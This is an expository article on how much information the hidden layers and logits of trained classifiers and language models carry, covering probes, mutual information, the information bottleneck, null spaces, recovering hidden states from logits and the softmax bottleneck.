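# Information in the hidden layers and in the logits of trained classifiers

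## The layers of a classifier and what is being compared

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "truck". A neural network does this in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces a score for every class, called a logit. The layers between the input and the logits are the hidden layers, the numbers they produce are activations, and each position in a hidden layer's list is a unit.

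Training adjusts the network's weights until the correct class usually gets the highest score, or logit. It shapes the hidden layers only through their effect on the logits, so a hidden layer can carry information about the input that the logits lack. Researchers have tried to measure how much information each layer carries, and whether two separately trained networks carry the same information in the same layers. The results matter for training small networks to copy large ones, and for judging what a company reveals when it lets outsiders see a model's logits.

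### One image through a ten-layer network

One example is Tiny-10, a small image classifier that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues trained many times for *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Its inputs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and ship. Each pixel has three colour values, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

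The network starts with eight convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. After each convolution, the network rescales the values and sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU function). Some layers move their filters two pixels at a time (a stride of two), which halves the height and width of the grid. The channel counts below come from Kornblith and colleagues, and the grid sizes follow from the strides and the padding.

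| Stage | Output for one image | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| Convolutions 1–2, 16 channels | 32 × 32 × 16 | 16,384 |
| Convolutions 3–5, 32 channels | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 6, 64 channels | 8 × 8 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Convolutions 7–8, 64 channels | 6 × 6 × 64 | 2,304 |
| Global average pooling | 64 | 64 |
| Logits | 10 | 10 |

Global average pooling replaces each of the 64 final grids with its mean. What remains is a vector h of 64 numbers, none of them negative. This is the last hidden layer, which many papers call the penultimate layer. Write d for its width, so that here d = 64, and C for the number of classes, here 10. The final linear layer then computes the logits z:

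z = Wh + b

W is a matrix with C rows, one for each class, and d columns, and b is a list of C constants. The logit for "frog" is the sum of the 64 activations, weighted by the frog row, plus the frog constant. In Tiny-10 this layer has 640 weights and 10 constants. Because it maps 64 numbers to 10, some changes to h don't change any logit.

One step remains. Logits can be any size and either sign, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

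pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier gives logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck, their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Tiny-10 predicted the right class for 89.4% of images on average.

### Language models as classifiers with very many classes

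A language model also ends in a linear layer and a softmax. Its classes are tokens, which are words and word fragments, and at each step it predicts the next one. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes most such models as feature extractors for a multi-class classifier, and notes that the classification problem is unusual because the classes commonly outnumber the hidden units by orders of magnitude.

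Published sizes support this. *VASAE* (2026) lists the dimensions of two widely studied models, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that have the same width and share a larger vocabulary.

| Network | Hidden width d | Classes C | Logits per hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-10 | 64 | 10 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 65 |
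| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 31 |
| gpt-oss (both sizes) | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 |

Although gpt-oss has about seventy times as many logits as numbers in its last hidden layer, the logits hold no more information than that layer. The network computes all 201,088 of them from the same 2,880 numbers, so they cannot vary independently. Godey and Artzi show that a matrix of logits for any number of text passages has rank at most d, the width of the last hidden layer. The table does show a difference between the final layers of the two kinds of network. A matrix that maps 64 numbers to 10 must lose information, while one that maps 2,880 numbers to 201,088 need not. A finding about what logits lack in a ten-class image classifier may therefore not hold for a language model.

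### Representations, probes and distillation

Each h describes one image. To study a layer, researchers run n inputs through the network and stack the results into an n × p matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer of Tiny-10 gives a 10,000 × 64 matrix and its logits give a 10,000 × 10 matrix. A convolutional layer produces a block of numbers per image, which one can flatten into a single row, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The matrix for Tiny-10's first convolution then has 16,384 columns, more than its 10,000 rows.

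A representation in this sense depends on both the network and the inputs. The same layer gives a different matrix for photographs of ships than for photographs of frogs, and any number computed from the matrix applies to the inputs used to produce it.

Two tools come up repeatedly in this work. The first is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the frozen activations of one layer to predict some attribute of the input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it the form softmax(Whₖ + b), where hₖ is the output of layer k and W and b are the probe's own parameters. The network's final layer has the same form. Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the classes that the network was trained to predict, but a probe can predict any attribute, such as the colour of an object in the background. A successful probe shows that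 the information is available in the layer. As Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) stress in *What do your logits know?*, it does not show that the network uses that information.

The other tool is distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs or activations of a teacher network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced one version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In it, the student matches the teacher's class probabilities, softened by dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had earlier matched the logits themselves.

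### Why hidden units have no fixed order

Suppose someone trains Tiny-10 twice, changing only the initialisation (the random weights from which training starts). Each run yields a 10,000 × 64 matrix for the last hidden layer. A network's hidden units can swap places without changing what the network computes, so the order of the columns is arbitrary. The two matrices therefore can't be meaningfully compared column by column, for example by checking whether unit 17 responds to the same images in both networks.

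For example, suppose the last hidden layer has two units with activations (2, 5), and the truck row of W is (−1, 3). Leaving out the constant, the truck logit is −2 + 15 = 13. If we swap the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the activations become (5, 2), the truck row becomes (3, −1), and the logit is 15 − 2 = 13. Every output for every image stays the same, but if we compare unit 1 across the two networks, its activation is 2 in the first and 5 in the second.

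The general argument is as short. A hidden layer followed by a linear layer computes a sum over units,

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + βⱼ),

where x is the input to the layer, wⱼ and βⱼ are the incoming weights and constant of unit j, aⱼ holds its outgoing weights, and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU. The order of the terms in a sum is arbitrary, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out in the same notation. In matrix form, with P a permutation matrix and W₁ and W₂ the weights before and after the hidden layer,

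W₂P⁻¹ σ(PW₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

The identity holds because σ acts on each unit separately and is the same function for all of them. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this permutation symmetry to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work.

According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), the units of a fully connected network whose hidden layers have widths n₁ to n_L can be reordered in at least n₁! × … × n_L! ways without changing the function the network computes. In a convolutional network, whole channels can be reordered, but the positions inside a filter cannot, because rearranging them produces a different convolution. For the eight convolutional layers of Tiny-10, the product of factorials is about 10⁴⁰⁰. Ordinary training favours none of these orderings, because the starting weights of all the units in a layer are drawn from the same random distribution.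 Two runs that learned identical features would still almost certainly store them in different columns.

Like the order of hidden units, the scale of their activations can change without changing the network's function. With ReLU, multiplying all the weights and the constant leading into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights leading out of it by 10 makes that unit's activations ten times larger but leaves the function the same. Some designs remove part of this freedom. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists linear residual connections and sparse connections among the features known to break the permutation symmetry of hidden units. Alain and Bengio also allow that two trained instances of a model may give their neurons entirely different roles, in which case no reordering would make the columns match.

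Unlike the units of a hidden layer, each logit has a class fixed by the training labels. For two networks to classify frogs correctly, the frog logit must be high for frogs in both. Klabunde and colleagues therefore treat the output columns, one per class, as already aligned, and warn against comparing outputs with measures made for hidden layers. A measure that ignores column order would give a perfect similarity score to two classifiers that put all their probability on different classes, one predicting "cat" wherever the other predicts "truck".

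Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use the corresponding fact about weights, which is that subtracting one vector a from every row of W lowers every logit by the same amount, a · h, and changes no prediction. Two networks can thus agree on every probability while their raw logits differ by an offset that varies from image to image. Subtracting the mean logit from each row of the logit matrix removes this offset. Hidden layers have no comparably simple correction, so researchers compare them with similarity measures, functions that take two representations of the same inputs and return one number. Two common measures are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs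 up the best-correlated directions in the two representations, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each representation arranges the inputs relative to one another.

### Information about the task and likeness between networks

We can ask how much a given layer reveals about the correct class, or how similar that layer is in two networks trained from different initialisations. These questions are easily confused because both concern what a layer contains, but they require different evidence. The first is usually answered with a probe, which requires one network and a set of labels. To answer the second, we give two networks the same inputs and compare their layers using a similarity measure such as CKA, which doesn't use labels.

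Class probes and similarity measures can give different results. For example, the last hidden layers of two networks might both separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly, while one also retains the colour of the background in large activations. A probe for the class would score 100% on both, but a similarity measure could rate them as quite different. Conversely, two early layers that both mainly encode the brightness of the image could be nearly identical, yet both be poor at distinguishing cats from dogs.

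Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry between hidden layers and outputs. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the disagreement. Networks that give similar outputs may still have dissimilar hidden layers.

Part of the reason is that a label contains little information. Alain and Bengio observe that a classifier with two classes, lion or no lion, has at most one bit of information to find in the image. For ten equally common classes, the maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A vector of 64 activations can hold far more information, and a similarity measure compares all of it, including any that is irrelevant to the class.

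## What it means for one layer to hold more information than another

Information theory, the source of the 3.3-bit limit on a ten-class label, gives one exact meaning to the claim that a layer holds information about the class. Before anyone looks at an image, the uncertainty about its class is the entropy of the label:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Someone who sees the activations T of a layer is usually less uncertain, and the average uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy H(Y|T). The mutual information between the layer and the label is the reduction:

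I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

If the activations always narrowed ten equally common classes down to two equally likely ones, one bit of uncertainty would remain, and the layer would hold about 2.3 bits of information about the label. The definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power who knows the true probability of every class given every possible list of activations, and no real probe meets that standard.

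### Why the logits cannot gain information about the label

The network computes the logits z from the last hidden layer h and from nothing else. Anyone who has h can therefore work out z, and learning z as well tells them nothing new: H(Y|h) = H(Y|h,z). Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(Y|h,z) ≤ H(Y|z). Together these give

I(z;Y) ≤ I(h;Y).

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) writes the data processing inequality as a chain from the input through every hidden layer to the prediction. Information about the label falls or stays level at each step, so by this measure no layer holds more of it than the raw pixels.

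The information lost at the final layer equals H(Y|z) − H(Y|h), so it cannot exceed H(Y|z), the uncertainty about the class given the logits. Fano's inequality gives an upper bound on that uncertainty from accuracy alone. For Tiny-10, which is 89.4% accurate on ten equally common classes, the bound is about 0.82 bits. Its last hidden layer could hold at most that much more information about the class than its logits do, and the true difference may be far smaller.

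### When the logits lose nothing

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the true class probabilities given h depend on h only through z. Two images with the same logits then have the same true class probabilities, even if their hidden activations differ. Statisticians call such a z sufficient for the label. A classifier that is always right meets this condition because its logits determine the class.

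A badly overconfident classifier can also meet this condition. Softmax turns the logits 4, 2 and −1 for cat, dog and truck into probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Suppose this network's logits are always twice as large as they should be. The true probabilities are then the softmax of 2, 1 and −0.5, or about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Anyone who knows the factor can recover these probabilities by halving the logits before applying softmax.

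*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by splitting cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, into two parts. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction. Refinement error is the loss left after the best possible correction of the outputs, and it equals the conditional entropy of the label given the output. Dividing all the logits by one constant (temperature scaling) can reduce calibration error but leaves refinement error unchanged. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times. A network's loss on new images can therefore rise because of overconfidence while its outputs are still becoming more informative about the class. These definitions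 use the softmax probabilities. The raw logits hold at least as much information, because they also include the common offset that softmax discards.

The condition fails when inputs with different true probabilities receive the same output. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a group of people to whom a classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, so the classifier is well calibrated, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The subgroups must be of equal size for the average to be 0.6. Knowing only the score leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each person, while knowing the subgroup leaves 0.36 on average. A hidden layer that separated the subgroups would therefore hold 0.61 bits that the score lacks.

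To look for such cases in real networks, Perez-Lebel and colleagues sorted images by the model's confidence in its top class. Within each band of confidence, they used the last hidden layer to divide the images into regions, then checked on separate images whether the model was right more often in some regions than in others. They tested 15 vision models trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no difference between regions. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys or tattoos, most of the models had substantial differences, and recalibrating the confidence did not remove them. The comparison does not show how much of this information the full logits hold, because it used only the confidence in the top class, and these models produce a thousand logits. It does suggest that outputs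 which are nearly sufficient on familiar images may not be on unfamiliar ones.

### The dispute over the information bottleneck

Researchers have also tried to measure how much information each layer holds about the input, I(X;T). According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer keeps what the input reveals about the label and discards the rest. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested whether training produces such layers. They trained networks to sort the 4,096 possible patterns of twelve binary digits into two classes. The networks had up to seven small hidden layers of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The researchers divided that range into 30 equal intervals, or bins, recorded only which bin each activation fell into, and computed the mutual information from these records.

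Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In the much longer compression phase that followed, the layers lost information about the input. The researchers believed this compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting.

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out that with units such as tanh, whose output always rises with their input, I(X;T) is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite set, then for all but a vanishingly small set of weights every input gets its own activations, and I(X;T) equals H(X). With 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits in every layer before, during and after training.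 Even a layer of three units can hold all 12 bits, because the activations for distinct inputs may differ only in distant decimal places. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does.

The compression must then have come from the bins. As training increases the weights, tanh units saturate, meaning that most of their outputs lie near −1 or 1 and fall into the same few bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, analysed a single tanh unit with a random input. As its weight grew, the binned information first rose and then fell towards one bit. With a ReLU unit, which has no upper limit, it only rose. In full networks, the tanh layers also compressed and the ReLU layers did not, though the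 ReLU networks still generalised to new inputs. Saxe and colleagues also note that the network itself does not use the bins, so the choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary.

Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned estimates in earlier work had been tracking how tightly inputs of the same class cluster in the hidden layers. They added a little random noise to every hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite, and saw it fall when these clusters tightened. When they trained the same network with a constraint on its weights that prevented tight clusters, compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

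More recently, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* by using hidden units that are either on or off, which keeps the information finite without bins or noise. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. In a large majority of the experiments, a layer's information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak, but the link between this compression and accuracy on new inputs varied with the task, the architecture and the regularisation. Compression therefore occurs, but the evidence does not support it as a general explanation of why networks generalise.

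Nothnagel and Geiger also show how little data researchers usually have for such estimates. With 10,000 test images they could reliably measure a layer of about ten on-off units. In wider layers nearly every image produces its own pattern, and the estimate levels off at log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the layer computes. The same problem affects information about the label. If no two of Tiny-10's test images have identical logits, the logits identify the image and therefore its class. A direct count would then give the full 3.3 bits, even though the network misclassifies a tenth of the images.

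### Networks in which every layer scores the same

Some networks are designed to lose no information. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an image classifier built from invertible steps. Each block splits its input into two halves, u and v, and outputs v and u + F(v), where F is a small stack of convolutions. Because the output includes v, one can compute F(v) and subtract it from the second part to recover u, even if F is not invertible. The network also rearranges pixels into extra channels where an ordinary network would discard some of them. Jacobsen and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet photographs from the last convolutional layer with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

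One version of i-RevNet matched the 24.7% ImageNet error of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, but had about seven times as many parameters. A version closer in size to ResNet-50 had an error of 26.7%. A network can therefore classify well without discarding information in its hidden layers. In both versions, every layer up to the final averaging and projection holds exactly as much information about the class as the pixels do, so the layers' mutual information with the class is the same for all of them and cannot be used to rank them. Yet when Jacobsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on successive layers of the smaller version, accuracy rose with depth, as it did in ResNet-50.

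*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard language models also almost surely produce different activations for different prompts, at the final token of the last hidden layer. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a smooth function of the weights, and shows that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of choosing. Ordinary gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also recovered exact prompts from a single layer's activations at all token positions, by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the observed values. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery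 as a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

### Decodable information

A more useful measure has to account for who is decoding. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it.

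Their alternative, V-information, fixes a family V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every label y. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see no input, and the V-information is the difference:

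I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers followed by a softmax, it measures what a linear probe can recover, which is what "decodable" usually means in work on neural networks. V-information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can rise when we process the data. For example, decrypting a message makes its content available to readers who could not decrypt it themselves. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) interprets the same mathematics more cautiously, saying that processing adds no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

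The exclusive-or (XOR) function shows the full effect. Let a and b each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | Label | ab | a + b − 2ab − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

Together a and b determine the label, so they hold one bit about it. A linear classifier computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 when the score is positive. To classify all four points correctly, it needs positive scores at (1,0) and (0,1), which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. It also needs zero or negative scores at (0,0) and (1,1), but these add up to the same expression, so no line can separate the classes.

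The result for V-information is stronger. Because the two sums are equal, any advantage on some inputs comes with an equal disadvantage on others, and log loss penalises the disadvantage at least as much as it rewards the advantage. The classifier therefore can't do better than predicting 50% every time, which gives a loss of one bit, so the linearly decodable information is zero. Its accuracy can still be better than chance, since the rule "predict 1 when a + b > ½" gets three of the four cases right.

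Suppose we add a hidden unit that computes ab. A ReLU unit can do this, because ab = max(0, a + b − 1) when a and b are 0 or 1. The score in the last column of the table is linear in a, b and ab, and it has the right sign in every row. Scaling it up brings the log loss as close to zero as we like, so the decodable information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

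The final layer of a classifier cannot produce such a rise. A linear probe on the logits z computes softmax(Az + c). Since z = Wh + b, where h is the last hidden layer, this equals softmax(AWh + Ab + c), which is a linear probe on h. A linear probe on h can therefore recover anything that a linear probe on the logits can. With limited data, the probe on the logits may still score higher because it has fewer parameters and so less room to overfit. For Tiny-10's ten classes, it has 110 parameters, while a probe on h has 650.

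A linear probe may predict the class only slightly better from h than from the logits. Training fits W and b to minimise the same log loss as a linear probe on h, so if it has found the best W and b for a given set of inputs, no linear probe on h can achieve a lower loss on those inputs. A linear probe gains from using h instead of the logits when the label or the inputs differ from those used in training, or when training stopped before finding the best W and b.

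### Probing one layer after another

Alain and Bengio applied this idea before V-information was named, by training a separate linear probe on each layer of a network. Fitting a linear softmax classifier is a convex problem, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A difference between two layers' scores therefore reflects the activations more than luck in training the probes.

Their largest test of every stage used ResNet-50 on ImageNet. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the image, leaving one number per channel. The error rates below are for classifying images the probes had not seen into a thousand classes.

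| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The error falls at almost every step, although by the data processing inequality no layer can gain information about the class. Some of the fall between the first and last rows may come from the growing number of channels, which gives later probes more features to use. That cannot explain the fall within a row, where the number of channels is constant. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes separable, so Alain and Bengio regard separability in the earlier layers as a by-product. Separability has often been observed to rise with depth, but other studies have found earlier layers that outperform later ones.

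### Controls for probes

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the layer. A multi-layer probe can compute ab itself and would solve XOR from the raw inputs, so its success would be little evidence of what the network had done. A linear probe can also be too powerful if it has enough inputs. Some early layers of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, have millions of activations per image, and Alain and Bengio gave their probes a random thousand of them from each layer, partly to prevent overfitting. They warn that a probe able to fit random labels would produce meaningless measurements.

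A control task tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. In language research, for example, one can assign each word in the vocabulary a random category, keep it the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the categories are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's category. If it does nearly as well on this task as on identifying parts of speech, a high score on parts of speech is weak evidence that the layer represents grammar.

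Another control is to probe an untrained network, which helps show how much of the improvement across layers comes from training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that in a network with random weights, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, so the architecture alone had made the digits easier to separate.

A low score shows only that the family of probes used could not extract the information from the available data. In the XOR example, a linear probe on a and b cannot decode the label, although the two inputs together determine it.

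None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. If Tiny-10 encoded background colour along a direction of h that its final weights ignore, a probe could read the colour perfectly even though the colour had no effect on any logit. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change or remove the direction that the probe reads, run the rest of the network, and see whether its predictions change. Even then, unchanged predictions may mean only that the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

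## How information is lost between the last hidden layer and the logits

The final linear layer, z = Wh + b, ignores any change to the last hidden layer h that W maps to zero. These changes form the null space of W, the set of all vectors n for which Wn = 0. Adding such an n to h leaves every logit as it was, because W(h + n) = Wh. Any h splits into a part that determines the logits and a part that cannot affect them:

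h = W⁺Wh + (I − W⁺W)h

Here I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. Multiplying Wh by W⁺ gives the shortest vector whose product with W is Wh. The first term is a weighted sum of the rows of W, and the second lies in the null space of W, at right angles to every row.

### Three images and two logits

Suppose a classifier has three hidden units and two classes, cat and dog, and its logits are the first two activations, z = (h₁, h₂). The rows of W are then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and b is zero.

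| Image | h | Logits (cat, dog) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1) | 0.731, 0.269 |
| 2 | (2, 1, −5) | (2, 1) | 0.731, 0.269 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 5) | (3, 2) | 0.731, 0.269 |

For image 1, the part that determines the logits is (2, 1, 0) and the part in the null space is (0, 0, 5). Image 2 differs from image 1 only in the null space, so the two images have the same logits. Image 3 has different logits from image 1 but the same probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The probabilities therefore depend only on the difference h₁ − h₂, and the three-dimensional vector h can change in two independent directions without affecting them.

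The effect of losing h₃ on the task depends on what h₃ encodes. If h₃ tracks the colour of the background, and cats and dogs are equally common against every colour, the logits have lost no information about the class. Suppose instead that 73.1% of the images with logits (2, 1) are cats, and that h₃ is 5 for all the cats and −5 for all the dogs among them. The probabilities are then well calibrated, but the logits leave 0.84 bits of uncertainty about the class while h leaves none, so h₃ is task-relevant and the logits are not sufficient for the label.

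Ordinary training would usually correct such a simple omission. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the weight from h₃ to the cat logit is (p − y)h₃, where p is the predicted probability of cat and y is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The gradient is (0.731 − 1) × 5 = −1.3 for a cat and 0.731 × (−5) = −3.7 for a dog. Both gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises the weight above zero and h₃ starts to affect the logits.

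The omission can persist if h₃ is related to the class only in new images, not in the training images. It can also persist if the relationship is not linear. Suppose h₃ is 0 for dogs and either 5 or −5, equally often, for cats. The gradients from the two groups of cats cancel and those from the dogs are zero, so the weight stays at zero. A probe that could square h₃ would identify every cat, but a weight on h₃ does not help the final linear layer.

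### Fewer classes than hidden units

The rank of W is the number of independent directions in h that affect the logits, and it cannot exceed the number of classes C. If the hidden width d is larger than C, the null space of W has at least d − C dimensions. This lower bound is 64 − 10 = 54 for Tiny-10 and 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Softmax usually removes one more dimension.

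These counts do not measure information in bits, because the network computes all its hidden units from the same image, and the part of h that W discards may be largely predictable from the part it keeps. If h₃ were always equal to h₁ + h₂ in the three-unit example, the logits would determine h even though W has a null space. But a single discarded dimension can also hold all the information needed to decide the class of an ambiguous image.

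### More classes than hidden units

In a language model W has far more rows than columns. If its d columns are linearly independent, it has full column rank and its null space contains only the zero vector. Two different values of h then always have different logits, and anyone who knows W, b and the complete logits can compute h:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(z − b)

The matrix in front of (z − b) is again the pseudo-inverse, in the form it takes when W has full column rank. For example, let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with b = 0. The activations h = (2, 1) give logits (2, 1, 3). Multiplying the logits by Wᵀ gives (5, 4), and WᵀW has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Solving 2h₁ + h₂ = 5 and h₁ + 2h₂ = 4 recovers h = (2, 1).

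Someone who has only the probabilities can often recover h as well. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so the unknown shift cancels. In the same example, z₁ − z₃ = −1 = −h₂ and z₂ − z₃ = −2 = −h₁, so h is again (2, 1). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They subtract the row of one chosen class from all the other rows of W. If d of the resulting rows are linearly independent, they form an invertible matrix that links the logit differences to h. They use the same matrix to show that the last hidden layers of two models with identical probabilities differ only by an invertible linear map.

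A small share of the logits is enough to recover the last hidden layer's activations, provided the corresponding rows of the output weight matrix are linearly independent. This takes 768 logits (1.5%) for GPT-2 small and 2,880 (1.4%) for gpt-oss.

Recovering h from the logits also depends on their precision. If moving h by one unit in some direction changes the logits by only 0.001 in total, a rounding error of that size can shift the recovered h by one unit. Stored logits may therefore lose information along a direction that could be recovered in exact arithmetic.

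A large vocabulary does not guarantee that W has full column rank. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models with 4,096 units in the last hidden layer and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, but built W as a product of two matrices with inner dimension D. With D = 32, the null space of W had at least 4,064 dimensions, even though there were twelve times as many classes as hidden units.

The other way to lose information is to keep only some of the logits. Seeing k logits gives k linear equations for the d entries of h, so when k is smaller than d, at least d − k dimensions of h remain undetermined. With 20 logits from gpt-oss, that is at least 2,860 of the 2,880 dimensions. If the visible logits are the largest, knowing that the rest are smaller narrows the possibilities but does not usually determine h. Many commercial interfaces show the top 20 logits, and Fedzechkina and colleagues found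 that even these can reveal facts about an image that the user never mentioned in the question.

### The softmax bottleneck

With more classes than hidden units, the final layer has a different limitation. The logits may preserve all of h, but h has too few dimensions to produce every possible set of logits. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, described this as a problem of matrix factorisation. Imagine a table A with one row for every context (the text so far) and one column for every token, whose entries are the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities. The model has to reproduce this table with a matrix of logits whose rank is at most d. Because softmax ignores a shift in each row, the logits need not equal A exactly, but such shifts change the rank of a matrix by at most one. It follows that if

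d < rank(A) − 1,

the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its hidden layers are.

How much this result matters in practice depends on the rank of A, which nobody can measure directly for natural language. Yang and colleagues suspected that the rank was high. They noted that "korea" often follows "north" in articles on international politics but rarely in textbooks on American history, and they doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could combine to express all such dependence on context. At the time, language models usually had a few hundred hidden units and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words.

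To test the idea, Yang and colleagues built a model that computes several softmax distributions from each context and averages the probabilities. Averaging after the softmax avoids the rank limit because the logarithm of a sum is not linear. On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an ordinary model with d = 400 produced a log-probability matrix of rank 400. The mixture, with d = 280 and about as many parameters, reached rank 9,981. Its test perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word) was 55.97, compared with 58.95 for the ordinary model. Averaging the hidden vectors before the softmax, which keeps the rank at 280, gave 57.55. This suggests that the improvement came partly from the extra components and partly from avoiding the rank limit. The mixture did not help in character-level models, which have too few classes for the limit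 to apply.

### How much the bottleneck matters

A limit on rank might prevent a model from ever choosing certain tokens. Suppose a model has one hidden unit and three tokens, red, green and blue, whose weights are −1, 0 and 1. Without the constants in b, blue has the highest logit when h is positive and red when h is negative, so green's logit can never be higher than both of the others. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) looked for such tokens in 150 public language and translation models. Thirteen of the models had some, but the tokens were so infrequent that they were unlikely to affect quality.

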